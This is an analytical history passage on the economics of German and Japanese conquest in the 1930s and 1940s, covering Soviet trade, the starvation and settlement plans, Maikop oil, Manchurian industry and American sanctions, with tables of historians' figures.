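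There are good reasons to doubt that Hitler said it. Burckhardt (1960), in *Aus den Erinnerungen an eine politische Mission*, reprints the report he gave British and French officials two days after the visit, and it mentions neither Ukraine nor a deal with Stalin. Britain and France were then opening military talks in Moscow, so they would have badly wanted to know that Hitler was considering a deal of his own. The historian Paul Stauffer examined the episode in his 1991 book *Zwischen Hofmannsthal und Hitler*. Steinert (1993), reviewing the book, finds in it many arguments for thinking Burckhardt invented the remark later, but does not consider the question settled.

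The 1939 report is better evidence of much the same belief. Hitler says that he needs land in the east for grain, and that free trade is no use to a country under blockade by the "mistress of the seas". He says he would rather lose two million men in battle than lose even more to hunger. He also boasts that the last two harvests were excellent, thanks to chemical fertiliser, but fears that the soil will one day be exhausted. His argument was therefore about a future blockade and future harvests, not a grain shortage in 1939.

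According to his adjutant's record, Hitler told his commanders in May 1939 that the dispute with Poland was really about expanding Germany's living space in the east and securing its food supply, not about Danzig. Burckhardt took this to mean Ukraine above all. Even without the disputed remark, other records show that Hitler wanted eastern farmland as protection against blockade.

### What Germany could buy from Stalin

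In a commercial agreement of February 1940, about six months after their non-aggression pact, the Soviet government promised Germany a million tonnes of grain, 900,000 tonnes of oil, 500,000 tonnes of iron ore and 100,000 tonnes of chrome ore within a year. In return, Germany was to supply machinery, coal and weapons, including an unfinished heavy cruiser. Soviet railways also carried rubber from East Asia to Germany, where the Royal Navy could not intercept it.

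The historian Edward Ericson, in *Feeding the German Eagle* (1999), compared what arrived with the stocks Germany held when it attacked.

| Material (thousand tonnes) | German stocks, June 1941 | Soviet deliveries since 1939 | Stocks without those deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | 1,381 | 1,624 | −243 |
| Oil products | 1,350 | 912 | 438 |
| Manganese ore | 205 | 190 | 15 |
| Rubber (mostly in transit from Asia) | 13.8 | 18.7 | −4.9 |

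The last column assumes that consumption would have been just as high without Soviet supplies, but Germany would have rationed more strictly. Even so, Soviet deliveries equalled two thirds of Germany's oil stocks at the start of the invasion, so the trade had helped Germany prepare to conquer the Soviet Union.

The trade was also growing. Karl Schnurre, who negotiated it for the German Foreign Ministry, reported in May 1941 that 208,000 tonnes of grain and 90,000 tonnes of oil had arrived in April. At that rate, Germany would have received about 2.5 million tonnes of grain and 1.1 million tonnes of oil a year. Schnurre thought Germany could ask for more than the existing agreements provided.

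The trade had drawbacks for Germany. The Soviet Union wanted machine tools and arms that the German forces also needed, and it withheld grain and oil for a time in early 1940 when German deliveries fell behind. The trade gave the Soviet Union the kind of hold over Germany that Germany had gained over its trading partners in the Balkans. In June 1940 the Soviet Union also annexed Bessarabia, which brought the Red Army closer to the Romanian oilfields. German leaders had reason to fear that Stalin might use his position against them, but invading guaranteed the loss of supplies they feared.

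### Planning for grain, oil and starvation

*The meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht* describes the invasion of the Soviet Union as the Third Reich's first campaign based on specific economic goals and plans. In February 1941, the economic planner General Thomas expected Germany's supplies of food and raw materials to improve soon after the invasion if the army advanced fast enough to save Soviet stocks from destruction, captured the Caucasus oilfields intact and solved the transport problem.

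Thomas thought that in a longer war the gains would also depend on whether the population stayed and cooperated, and whether the occupiers could find fuel, coal and electricity and keep the tractors running. Soviet collective farms relied heavily on tractors, so Germany could not get much grain from Ukraine without oil, most of which came from the Caucasus. He also said that rubber and some metals from East Asia would stop arriving. Historians disagree about whether he meant the report as a warning or as encouragement, but its conditions for success were clear enough to check against what happened.

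Herbert Backe, the senior official in the agriculture ministry, had a plan for food that depended less on cooperation. Russia had exported large amounts of grain before 1914 but now exported little. Backe attributed this to the growth of the Soviet urban population, which ate the former surplus. Under his plan, Germany would cut off the grain lands of the south from the cities and forests further north, which would make the surplus available again and leave the people in the north with nothing to eat.

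Senior officials discussed the plan on 2 May 1941. The only known record is a one-page set of minutes, which prosecutors later used at Nuremberg. In the English version, Harvard Law School's *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union* (1941), the officials agree that Germany can continue fighting only if Russia feeds all of Germany's armed forces in the third year of the war. They then accept that "many millions of people" will starve as a result. The translation understates the German phrase, *zig Millionen*, which means tens of millions.

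The minutes list oilseeds and oilcake (an animal feed) as the top priority, with grain second. This reflected Germany's long-standing shortage of fats. Only industries that supplied the troops or made things Germany lacked were to resume work. The officials also wanted special units to guard the vast areas between the main roads, which suggests that they expected trouble there.

Three weeks later Göring's economic staff issued agricultural guidelines based on the same reasoning. They wrote that tens of millions of people in the northern regions would become superfluous and would die or have to emigrate to Siberia. They argued that feeding these people from the south would reduce supplies to the rest of Europe and weaken Germany's ability to withstand the blockade, a concern rooted in the memory of German hunger in the First World War.

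In terms of the U − E test, the planners hoped to raise net extraction by cutting what the inhabitants consumed. This was almost the reverse of German policy in Western Europe, where the occupiers wanted most people to keep working so there would be something to tax. The plan could work only if starving people neither resisted nor found food elsewhere, and if the farmers who grew the surplus kept growing it.

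Hitler and his generals also expected a short campaign. In August 1939 Hitler told Burckhardt that a country does not murder its officers if it intends to fight a war, a reference to Stalin's purge of the Red Army. Van Evera says the purge helped convince German leaders that they could conquer an empire, as did their racist contempt for the Soviet state. A quick victory would have met Thomas's first conditions and left little time for the others to matter.

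### What the occupation yielded

According to figures used at Nuremberg, the German state trading company for farm produce had taken 9.2 million tonnes of grain from the occupied Soviet territories by the end of March 1944, along with 3.2 million tonnes of potatoes, 950,000 tonnes of oilseed and 622,000 tonnes of meat. The grain averaged about 3.3 million tonnes a year over the 33 months since the invasion, about a third more than Germany would have bought from the Soviet Union in a year at the rate of April 1941.

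The two figures are not equivalent, though, because the Soviet Union had delivered its grain to the German border, while most of the grain collected under the occupation went to German troops and officials in the east. Less than 2 million tonnes reached Germany. Feeding the army locally did save German food, since the soldiers would have eaten wherever they were, and to that extent the planners achieved their first aim. But Germany had sent some 3 million men east to take and hold the territory that fed them, so a fair account would subtract at least part of their rations from what the conquest gained.

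Other materials compare less well with trade.

- **Oil.** The Caucasus yielded practically nothing. Germany did obtain a few hundred thousand tonnes a year from eastern Galicia, which the Soviet Union had taken from Poland in 1939, but this was well below the 90,000 tonnes a month of April 1941.
- **Manganese.** The mines at Nikopol in Ukraine were the main success. They supplied German steelworks with large amounts of ore until the Red Army retook the area in early 1944.
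- **Coal and iron.** The Donets basin had been the Soviet Union's largest coalfield. The Germans restored so little of its production that they had to bring in coal from Silesia to run trains in Ukraine.
- **Rubber.** Deliveries from Asia through Siberia ended with the invasion. Germany then had to rely on synthetic rubber and a few ships that ran the blockade.

In *German Rule in Russia* (1957), the historian Alexander Dallin estimated that Germany got only about one seventh as much from the occupied Soviet territories as from France. Klemann's figures for all of occupied Europe show that the east contributed far less per person than the west. Eastern food still mattered to Germany. The government had to cut rations at home in the spring of 1942, and raised them again that autumn after Göring demanded more from every occupied country. But these deliveries came from France and Poland as well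 as from Ukraine.

Thomas's conditions help explain why the Soviet territories yielded so little. The first was that the Germans should capture stocks and equipment before the Soviets destroyed them. On 3 July 1941 Stalin told the population not to leave the enemy a single kilogram of grain or litre of fuel. Soviet officials moved more than 1,500 large factories east, drove off livestock and removed or wrecked tractors. They could not do this everywhere, and the Germans found much of the 1941 harvest still in the fields, but few machines were left to bring it in.

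The shortage of tractors and fuel continued. Peasants harnessed cows or pulled ploughs themselves, because the armies had taken many of the horses. Germany eventually sent several thousand tractors and large numbers of ploughs and scythes to the east, which used steel its own industry could have used. Transport was just as difficult. Soviet railways had a wider gauge than German ones, so engineers had to relay the track or transfer the loads. Trains carrying ammunition also usually took priority over trains carrying grain.

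German policy also alienated the people whose cooperation Thomas had thought necessary. Many Ukrainian peasants hated the collective farms and hoped the Germans would abolish them. The occupiers mostly kept them, because it was easier to seize grain from one large farm than from many small ones. They also shot civilians in reprisals and deported young people to work in Germany. More people joined the partisans, who attacked railways and German collecting points, especially in Belarus. The German army responded by burning villages, which destroyed farms and drove away or killed the people who worked them.

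The retreating Soviet authorities did some of this damage and would have done it under any German policy. But the Germans could have distributed land, fed the cities and paid for crops. A milder occupation would have left less grain to take at first, but probably more in later years. Backe's plan sacrificed those later harvests because Germany expected to need the food sooner.

### Maikop, August 1942 to January 1943

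After the failure to take Moscow in 1941, Hitler directed the main offensive of 1942 at the Caucasus. Friedrich Paulus, who commanded the army that surrendered at Stalingrad, testified at Nuremberg that Hitler told his generals he would have to end the war if he did not get the oil of Maikop and Grozny. In *Hitler's Quest for Oil* (1995), the historian Joel Hayward gives the annual output of the three main fields as 19 million barrels at Maikop, 32 million at Grozny and 170 million around Baku. Maikop, the field nearest to the German forces, produced less than a tenth of the total.

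Before the invasion, the German armed forces set up a technical brigade of oil specialists to follow the front and restore captured wells. It grew to several thousand men. German tanks entered the town of Maikop on 9 August 1942. From the hills, the troops could see smoke from burning oil stores. Most of the wells lay to the south-west, closer to the mountains, where the Red Army was still fighting.

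Soviet oil workers had removed or wrecked the pumps, derricks and power plant, burned the stocks and blocked the wells with concrete and scrap metal. Drilling a new well is often quicker than clearing one blocked in this way, but it requires rigs, pipes, electricity and skilled crews. The rigs had to travel more than a thousand kilometres over damaged railways that also supplied an army group. Once the specialists reached the fields, they worked under the threat of partisan attack. In November Göring complained that Germany had still not benefited from wells it had captured months before.

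By January 1943 the Germans were getting no more than 70 barrels a day from Maikop, according to Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, *The Prize* (1991). The field had produced about 52,000 barrels a day before the war, so they had restored little more than a thousandth of its output. Even if all of it had become petrol, a day's output (about 11,000 litres) would have filled the tanks of about two dozen Panzer IVs. The defeat at Stalingrad then threatened to trap the German forces in the Caucasus, and the Red Army retook Maikop on 29 January, less than six months after losing it.

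The technical failure at Maikop might not have been permanent. In 1916 a British officer wrecked the Romanian oilfields just before the Germans arrived, but the Germans restored output to about a third of its pre-war level in 1917 and about 80 per cent in 1918. With a similar amount of time, they could probably have produced a useful quantity of oil at Maikop. But they would also have needed refineries and a way to move the oil. The Soviet fleet still threatened the Black Sea, there were few tankers, and the railways were already overloaded. The conquest could help Germany in a long war only if Germany could hold out until the oil arrived.

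Germany never reached Grozny or Baku. The offensive still damaged the Soviet economy by interrupting shipments along the Volga and forcing engineers to shut wells at Baku and move equipment east. Soviet oil output fell from 33 million tonnes in 1941 to 18 million in 1943. Germany gained by weakening its enemy but got no fuel for further conquests. The Red Army had enough oil to keep advancing, partly because the Soviet Union had started with so much and partly because the United States sent aviation fuel.

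### American scale and German land

Hitler wanted more from the east than grain and oil for the war. The historian Adam Tooze argues that he also wanted land on which Germany could become as rich and powerful as the United States. In *22 June 1941* (2026), which reprints part of his book *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), Tooze calls the invasion "the last great land grab" of European colonialism. In the autumn of 1941 Hitler repeatedly compared it to the conquest of the American West and said the Volga would be Germany's Mississippi.

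The economic argument for conquest started from the view that many German farms were too small. From the summer of 1940, agronomists under Konrad Meyer surveyed 4,500 villages and judged that a farm needed at least 18 hectares, and in some regions nearly 30, to give a family a decent income. In areas such as the Rhineland, where families divided land among their heirs, the agronomists marked more than 30 per cent of farms for merger or closure. Most of the displaced farmers could keep farming only if Germany had more land. Meyer's plan for the east, the *Generalplan Ost*, would have given them farms of at least 20 hectares and settled at least 10 million Germans there over 20 to 30 years.

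The planners wanted no more than a third of the workforce to farm, and a population density of 80 people per square kilometre, compared with 133 in Germany in 1939. Tooze sees this as a plan to raise living standards by combining new land and resources with German capital and skill.

On this account, Hitler was in a hurry because the United States was already far ahead. Equitable Growth's *Thoughts on David Frum’s Excellent Review of Adam Tooze’s Superb “The Deluge”* cites Tooze's view that historians have underestimated how clearly Hitler saw the American threat. It also cites Tooze's judgement that Germany had already missed its chance to catch up, since the two countries last had similar populations around 1870. Even a successful conquest might not have given Germany the scale of the United States.

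Some evidence counts against putting America at the centre. Burckhardt remarks that Hitler did not mention the United States when he explained his war plans to his commanders in May 1939, and concludes that American industry played no part in his thinking. One briefing cannot outweigh what Hitler had written in 1928 or said in 1941, but it suggests that blockade and food supply were more immediate concerns for him in 1939 than competition with America.

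The economist Robert Gordon makes a more basic objection in *Did Economics Cause World War II?* (2008), his review of Tooze's book. He argues that Poland and Ukraine had even less land per person than Germany, so Germany could not relieve its shortage by annexing them with their inhabitants. This makes sense if land is measured per farmer. By total population, Poland and Ukraine were less crowded than Germany, but a much larger share of their people lived by farming. Annexing them would have lowered the average amount of land per farmer, so the land could help German farmers only if someone removed the people already on it.

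Gordon's point weakens land scarcity as an explanation of the plans more than it weakens Tooze's description of them. Tooze agrees that the settlement scheme required mass expulsion, and the planners said so themselves. Many countries had crowded farms, but their governments did not plan to empty their neighbours' land. Germany could have moved surplus farmers into industry and imported more food, as West Germany did after 1945 with less land than before. To choose conquest instead, its leaders had to expect another blockade and regard the inhabitants of the east as people they could remove.

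### How the economic aim led to mass murder

Germany's plans to seize food and land both required removing the local population, although on different timescales. Backe's plan would have starved the cities within a year or so to feed the German army. The *Generalplan Ost* would have expelled 80 to 85 per cent of Poles, 75 per cent of Belarusians and 64 per cent of Ukrainians over a generation. According to Tooze, the lowest estimate in its drafts was 31 million people, not counting Jews, and a more realistic figure was close to 45 million. The planners had no clear idea where these people would go, and by late 1942 officials were discussing the "physical annihilation" of whole populations.

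In Tooze's account, the murder of the Jews was the first step in the same colonial programme. Economic aims alone do not explain it, because the Nazis killed Jews whose labour they badly needed, including in countries where they had no plans to settle Germans. But officials who had already accepted that tens of millions would starve had little reason to object to further killing, and they sometimes used food shortages to argue for killing Jews faster.

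Deporting people was slow and disrupted farming even on a small scale. In annexed western Poland, one early plan called for deporting 3.4 million Poles and a million Jews. By the end of 1940 the Germans had moved 305,000. Most Polish farmers there were refusing to plant for the next season because they did not expect to own their farms at harvest. More than 530,000 ethnic Germans had come from further east to take over Polish land, but most were living in transit camps.

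In the summer of 1942 the SS chief, Heinrich Himmler, ordered the removal of all Poles from the Zamość region as a trial of the larger eastern programme. The operation met armed resistance and tied up thousands of German police, soldiers and auxiliaries. Tens of thousands of Poles escaped to the forests, and the SS abandoned the operation in the summer of 1943. The full programme would have involved at least a hundred times as many people as the 305,000 already deported from western Poland.

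The Germans carried out the starvation plan only in part, because they had too few troops to seal off every city and people went to the countryside to find food. They starved Leningrad, where about a million civilians died, and cut supplies to Kyiv and Kharkiv. Soviet prisoners of war could not leave to look for food, and about 2 million of them had died by February 1942, most from hunger, disease and cold. That spring Germany was so short of labour that it began deporting hundreds of thousands of Soviet civilians to work on its farms and in its factories.

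## Manchuria and the war in China, 1931–1940

The Japanese army seized Manchuria in September 1931, sixteen months before Hitler became chancellor of Germany. Japan held the region for fourteen years, much longer than Germany held any of its conquests, and had time to build mines, power stations and steelworks there. But within six years of seizing Manchuria, the army had advanced into the rest of China and started a war it could not finish.

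### Ishiwara's reasoning

Ishiwara Kanji, the staff officer who did most to plan the seizure, belonged to the same circle of total-war officers as Nagata Tetsuzan. Both had lived in Germany after the First World War and drawn the same lesson from its defeat. According to *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s* (Okazaki and Okubo, 2024), Ishiwara told fellow officers that if Japan could use the resources of the whole of China, it could keep fighting without any burden on itself.

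*Manchurian Atlas* (Zhao 2015) explains that Ishiwara expected a "Final War" between Japan and the United States. He believed that Japan had to occupy Manchuria, and the rest of China if necessary, to prepare for it. He wanted the army to govern Manchuria directly and build heavy industry there, rather than run it as an ordinary colony that sold raw materials and bought Japanese manufactures.

Japan had won control of a railway in southern Manchuria from Russia in 1905. By 1929 the South Manchuria Railway Company had more than 100 subsidiaries and assets of over a billion yen, and it made a net profit of 74.9 million yen that year. The Depression and competition from Chinese enterprises had reduced the annual profit to 47.8 million by 1931. Japan was still earning money in Manchuria without having to govern it, but the local Chinese ruler, Zhang Xueliang, controlled most of the territory,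 and Ishiwara could not plan a war economy around resources that Zhang might withhold.

### The seizure and the foreign response

On 18 September 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force that guarded the railway, set off an explosion on the line near Mukden and blamed the Chinese, as a pretext to invade. Ishiwara and his colleague Itagaki Seishirō had planned the operation, and the government in Tokyo approved it soon afterwards. The army held almost all of Manchuria by the end of the year. In March 1932 it set up a nominally independent state, Manchukuo, under Puyi, the last emperor of China.

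China appealed to the League of Nations, but the leading members of the League's Council opposed sanctions, as did the American president, Herbert Hoover. A secret British study of March 1932 concluded that sanctions would have almost no effect without American help. It also concluded that even with that help, Japan could easily find loopholes, and closing them would require a state of war. The League sent a commission under the British peer Lord Lytton, which rejected Japan's claim of self-defence but did not mention sanctions.

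In February 1933 the League declared Manchukuo illegitimate, and Japan withdrew. Okazaki and Okubo note that Japanese officials thought leaving would make sanctions less likely, since the League had designed its procedures mainly for disputes between members. Britain briefly stopped selling arms to both Japan and China. By 1934 Neville Chamberlain, then Britain's finance minister, was trying to arrange a non-aggression pact with Japan so that Britain could concentrate on Europe.

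The Soviet Union responded more strongly. Manchukuo gave Japan a long land border with it, and Soviet forces in the Far East tripled between 1931 and 1935. By the end of 1935, Japanese army planners described their military advantage in the region as "vanishing". Taking Manchuria had therefore helped create a threat that Japan would need Manchuria's new industries to meet.

### The five-year plan of 1937

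Ishiwara joined the General Staff in Tokyo in August 1935 and began pressing for faster development. He relied on Miyazaki Masayoshi, a researcher at the railway company who had studied in Petrograd in 1917 and followed Soviet economic planning ever since. Both men admired the Soviet five-year plans, though not communism.

In June 1936 Ishiwara drafted a national policy under which Japan would complete its main preparations for war with the Soviet Union by 1941. Until then, it would reduce hostilities with China and stay on good terms with the United States. In January 1937 officials in Tokyo and Manchukuo completed a detailed plan based on Miyazaki's targets. Its budget was 2.58 billion Manchukuo yuan (one yuan was worth one yen). More than half was for mining and industry, and planners expected Japan to provide 78 per cent of the total.

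| Manchurian industry | Capacity, end of 1936 | Target for 1941, set in January 1937 | Target as revised in May 1938 | Result in 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal (million tonnes) | 13.6 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 24.1 |
| Pig iron (million tonnes) | 0.85 | 2.53 | 4.85 | 1.43 |
| Steel ingots (million tonnes) | 0.58 | 1.85 | 3.55 | 0.56 |
| Electric power (megawatts) | 459 | 1,405 | 2,571 | 1,000 |

These figures from Zhao show rapid growth in coal and electricity. Coal output reached 89 per cent of the original target, although mine managers achieved this by employing hundreds of thousands of Chinese miners rather than installing machinery. Power capacity reached 71 per cent of its target and pig iron 57 per cent. Steel reached only 30 per cent, and output was lower in 1941 than in 1938.

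Fuel was the largest item in the industrial budget. The planners wanted to make 1.6 million tonnes of it a year from coal and oil shale, but Manchuria produced about 280,000 tonnes in 1941. Officials closed one synthetic oil plant and sold another to the army as a fuel depot. The region's largest oilfield, at Daqing, was not discovered until 1959.

These results cost much more than planned. Total investment from 1937 to 1941 was 6.8 billion yuan, of which Japan supplied 59 per cent, or about 4 billion. Inflation caused part of the increase. The war in China caused another part, because it led officials to raise the targets in 1938 and again in 1939. Even with the extra money, officials could not get all the machinery they needed, because neither Japan nor any foreign supplier could deliver it fast enough. They increasingly gave up plans for finished goods such as cars and concentrated on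 materials for Japan's immediate use.

### What Japan received from Manchuria

Over eight years of war from 1937, Manchuria sent Japan about 7.8 million tonnes of coal, 4.2 million tonnes of iron, 520,000 tonnes of fuel and 12,000 tonnes of aluminium. Zhao notes that most of Manchuria's material help came after 1941. The coal averaged about a million tonnes a year, compared with the 62 million tonnes that Japan itself mined in 1941. The iron was more useful, averaging just over half a million tonnes a year, or about a ninth of Japan's pig iron output in 1941.

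Japan sent more to Manchuria than it received. Between 1933 and 1941, it sold the region goods worth 5 billion yuan more than it bought, and invested about 5.8 billion yuan there. The two figures are close because Japan lent Manchuria the money to buy Japanese goods. For example, a new steelworks might buy cement and machinery from a Japanese firm with money it had raised by selling bonds in Japan. The trade gap continued until at least 1944.

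Measured by net extraction, then, Manchuria was a drain on Japan. This measure is somewhat unfair to the planners, because much of what Japan sent was meant to produce goods later. Manchuria also supplied the Japanese forces stationed there, and official prices may have undervalued its exports. Still, the steel and machines used to build up Manchuria were not available to industry at home. Japan produced 4.37 million tonnes of steel products in 1941, barely more than the 4.32 million of 1936 and far below its target of 7 million.

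Liberman nevertheless considers the Japanese empire evidence that conquest can be cumulative. He writes in the opening of his chapter on it, excerpted in Perlego's *Japanese Empire*, that Japan achieved rapid industrial growth in countries it had conquered, that much of this growth appears to have been efficient, and that modernization did not lead to effective resistance. He is writing about Taiwan and Korea as well as Manchuria, and he blames Japan's ruin on its later expansion into China and Southeast Asia.

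For Manchuria, Liberman's findings on growth and resistance are more convincing than the claim that the empire added to Japan's strength. Growth in a colony does not necessarily benefit the colonizer, especially if the colonizer pays for it. Historians also disagree about how much Japan gained from its older colonies. Kimura's study of Korea between 1910 and 1939 finds that the common view of the colony as highly profitable for Japan is not well founded. Manchuria also had more industry in 1931 than Liberman suggests. Zhang's arsenal at Mukden was the largest arms enterprise in China, so Japan was partly taking over and expanding existing industry.

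The best defence of Japan's investment in Manchuria is that war cut it short. Mines and hydroelectric dams take years to build, and Liberman accepts that developing a conquered territory will not be profitable if the conqueror has too little time. In 1944 Manchuria could produce 31 million tonnes of coal and 2.1 million tonnes of iron a year, well above its output in 1941. The Soviet army invaded in August 1945 and removed much of the machinery, but Chinese governments later rebuilt the region's heavy industry on what remained.

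But Ishiwara had wanted Manchuria for a war he expected within his own career, not as a source of wealth for the 1950s. In November 1940 the Japanese government still allowed ten more years to make its economic bloc self-sufficient. The investment could make Japan more secure only if the army avoided a major war in the meantime.

### From north China to full war

The Kwantung Army invaded the neighbouring province of Jehol in January 1933 and advanced towards the Great Wall. After a ceasefire that May, the army began setting up friendly local governments in north China as a buffer for Manchukuo. Van Evera describes this kind of reasoning, in which each territory needs another to protect it, as having no limit.

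North China also had high-grade iron ore and good coking coal, which Japan and Manchuria lacked. In 1939 the Japan Times Weekly, quoted by Perlego, wrote that Japan wanted China's raw materials and markets and wanted China's resources "attuned to her economic and strategic needs" in case of war with Russia. Taking Manchuria had thus given the army a border to defend and a steel industry that needed better coal.

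Japan's advance also made the Chinese government more determined to resist. In November 1935 it introduced a new currency with British help, after Japan had refused to join a joint loan. The currency helped stabilise the economy and gave Chinese leaders more confidence. It also circulated in the northern provinces that the Japanese army was trying to detach from the rest of China.

In late 1936 Ishiwara flew to Manchuria to try to stop the Kwantung Army from interfering in Inner Mongolia. Mutō Akira, one of its staff officers, replied that they were only following the example Ishiwara had set in 1931. Ishiwara had shown that officers could seize territory without orders and be promoted for it, which made it hard for him to demand obedience.

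On 7 July 1937, Japanese and Chinese troops exchanged fire near the Marco Polo Bridge outside Beijing. The Japanese government sent reinforcements, and the Chinese government also chose to escalate. By August the two armies were fighting in Shanghai. In December the Japanese captured the capital, Nanjing, where they murdered tens of thousands of prisoners and civilians. Japanese commanders had expected a short campaign to secure the area behind Manchukuo before a war with the Soviet Union. But the Chinese government moved inland, eventually to Chongqing, and kept fighting.

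Ishiwara, now head of operations at the General Staff, opposed the war. The cabinet had accepted the Japanese part of the industrial plan only in June, and the plan depended on several years of peace. He thought a war in China would use up the steel and money the plan required, leave Japan exposed to the Soviet Union and trap the army as Spain had trapped Napoleon's. His superiors moved him out of the General Staff that autumn.

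Ishiwara objected mainly to the timing. He had also counted on resources from north China, and in the 1920s he had claimed that China could supply a Japanese war effort. By 1937 he could see that Japan would first have to defeat and police a very large country, and he had not accounted for what this would require when he made his earlier claim.

### What the war in China consumed

By 1939 Japan had roughly 700,000 soldiers in China, not counting those in Manchuria. About 185,000 Japanese soldiers died in the war before the end of 1941, along with millions of Chinese soldiers and civilians. In the first three months of the war, the Japanese government set aside about 2.5 billion yen for the fighting, almost as much as the original budget for five years of development in Manchuria.

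The armed forces' share of government spending had reached about 45 per cent by then, according to *Economic Concerns and Bureaucratic Politics in Japan's Interwar Years*, a student essay on Barnhart's history of Japanese war planning. The army and navy also competed for steel and oil, and the navy supported more aggressive foreign policies in return for larger allocations. The military's demands took materials from the civilian economy and from the export industries that earned foreign currency.

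Food consumption per person fell every year from 1937. A Japanese survey in December 1943 compared children born in 1924 with children born in 1931. The younger group had grown less by the same age in industrial areas, but not in farming and fishing areas. The period it covers includes two years of the Pacific War, but Okazaki and Okubo conclude that nutrition in industrial areas had begun to worsen in the late 1930s.

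Barnhart (1987) concludes that the war in China, which was meant to make Japan self-sufficient, made it more dependent on the United States. Japan needed American scrap metal, oil and machine tools to keep fighting and building factories. The war also gave Americans a reason to stop selling Japan these goods, as some early planners had feared.

Scrap provides the clearest evidence. Japanese steelmakers used more scrap than pig iron, and bought much of it from the United States.

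| Year | Scrap used in Japan (million tonnes) | Imported from all countries (million tonnes) | Imported from the United States (million tonnes) | American share of all scrap used (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 3.34 | 1.50 | 1.03 | 31 |
| 1937 | 4.39 | 2.42 | 1.78 | 40 |
| 1938 | 4.27 | 1.36 | 1.01 | 24 |
| 1939 | 4.66 | 2.56 | 2.18 | 47 |
| 1940 | 4.41 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 25 |
| 1941 | 3.40 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 3 |

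In Okazaki and Okubo's figures, Japan's imports of American scrap more than doubled between 1936 and 1939. They fell in 1938, probably because Japan was short of foreign currency, and again from 1940 because of American restrictions.

The evidence for oil is more mixed. In 1939 Japan spent 79 per cent of its oil import budget in the United States and less than 1 per cent in Manchuria, so eight years of expansion on the mainland had done almost nothing to solve the problem. But a British study in 1937 found that the war in China did not use much oil and that Japan had large reserves. Japan's reliance on American oil was also older than the war, though the fighting in China made it more dangerous. *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer* (Lehmann, 2009) examines the origins of this reliance in trade between the two countries from 1918 onwards.

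Conquest brought in somewhat more iron ore. In 1939 Japan still imported over 80 per cent of its supply, and only 22 per cent of those imports came from Korea, Manchuria and China. After 1941, occupied China became one of Japan's main sources of ore because the crossing was short and fairly safe from American submarines. Occupied north China therefore helped Japan survive the blockade, but Japan had gone to war with the United States largely because of its conflict with China.

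### The cycle of aggression and sanctions

Okazaki and Okubo describe Japan's path to the Pacific War as a self-reinforcing cycle. Japan seized territory so it could survive without foreign supplies. Other countries responded by restricting those supplies, which strengthened the argument in Tokyo for seizing more territory. Each side could then treat the other's actions as proof that its own policy was right.

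The United States was slow to restrict trade with Japan. Neither Japan nor China declared war in 1937, because the American Neutrality Act would have stopped both from buying American arms. President Franklin Roosevelt sympathised with China and chose not to apply the law. In October he called for a "quarantine" of aggressor states but took no economic action. After Japanese aircraft sank an American gunboat, the *Panay*, in December, he considered seizing Japanese assets and cutting off oil, but decided the risk of war was too great.

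Britain was just as cautious. Chamberlain, now prime minister, thought confronting Japan would be "suicidal" while Germany and Italy threatened Britain in Europe. British officials estimated that even joint sanctions with the United States would take one or two years to work. In September 1938 the League said its members could impose sanctions on Japan if they wished, but none acted on that decision.

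The first American measures were limited, and the government tightened them over two years.

| Date | Japanese action beforehand | American measure |
|---|---|---|
| June 1938 | Bombing of Chinese cities | "Moral embargo": the government asks firms not to sell Japan aircraft parts, bombs or torpedoes |
| July 1939 | Continued war in China | Notice that the commercial treaty of 1911 will end |
| December 1939 | Continued war in China | Moral embargo extended to aluminium, molybdenum and equipment for making aviation fuel |
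| January 1940 | Continued war in China | The treaty ends, leaving the government free to restrict trade |
| July 1940 | Pressure on the European colonies in Southeast Asia | Exporters need licences for aviation fuel and high-grade scrap |
| September–October 1940 | Occupation of northern French Indochina | Ban on exports of all iron and steel scrap |

Other countries also aided China or restricted exports to Japan. The Soviet Union had lent China 250 million dollars by mid-1939 and supplied tanks and aircraft. Australia stopped selling iron ore to Japan in May 1938 and removed Japan from a planned mining project. France banned ore exports from Indochina to Japan that September. Together these measures were a much looser response than a military alliance, but they reduced Japan's access to materials it had gone to war to secure.

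Japanese officials had expected something like this. A committee of the Planning Board, which coordinated the war economy, had studied the League's sanctions against Italy, as German planners had done. It recognised that Japan was vulnerable, but thought that domestic production could limit the damage and that Japan could retaliate against Western property in China.

The historian Akio Watanabe, cited by Okazaki and Okubo, argues that the early American measures encouraged this confidence. They were too weak to stop Japan but strong enough to suggest that harsher ones might follow, and they left the Japanese unsure what the United States intended. This helped the hawks in Tokyo, who argued that Japan could cope with sanctions for a while and then become self-sufficient by taking the Western colonies in Southeast Asia.

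The scrap embargo gave them some grounds for this view, because it hurt Japan's steel industry but did not halt it. Steelmakers used more pig iron, and the government collected scrap from public buildings and later from homes. Domestic scrap supply rose from 2.1 million tonnes in 1939 to 4.3 million in 1943.

It is less clear that firmer action would have worked. If the United States had cut off oil in 1937, Japan would have had a weaker navy and no German victories in Europe to exploit, but it might still have attacked. Roosevelt feared this after the *Panay* incident. When the United States did cut off oil in the summer of 1941, Japan went to war rather than withdraw from China. Watanabe's argument explains well how half-measures affected the debate in Tokyo, but it does not show that full sanctions would have deterred Japan earlier.

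The cycle also explains some stages of Japanese expansion better than others. When the army took Manchuria in 1931 and moved further into China in 1937, nobody had yet imposed serious sanctions, so it was responding to the possibility of a future blockade. Actual restrictions mattered more from 1938, but they were only one reason Japan turned south. In the summer of 1939 the Kwantung Army started a border battle with Soviet forces at Nomonhan and lost badly, which persuaded many army planners to give up on expanding north.

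Germany's defeat of France and the Netherlands in 1940 left their Asian colonies almost undefended. Japan sent troops into northern Indochina that September, partly to close a supply route to China and partly to gain a base for a move further south. The war in China had also worsened Japan's shortages, which made the oil, bauxite and rubber beyond Indochina more attractive.

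## Southeast Asian oil, 1940–1945

In 1940 the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and British Borneo produced about 65 million barrels, roughly twice what Japan expected to use in a year of war. Japan had captured most of the fields by the end of March 1942 and got oil from them sooner than its planners expected, but two years later its navy was running short of fuel.

### The failed oil talks and the embargo

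The German victories of May and June 1940 cut the Dutch colony off from its home country. In a draft policy paper that July, Japanese army staff officers called for a self-sufficient economic sphere that would reach into Southeast Asia and end Japan's dependence on Britain and the United States. Government and military leaders adopted a version of the paper later that month. They agreed to try diplomacy first but to use force if a good opportunity arose, and hoped to fight only Britain if war came.

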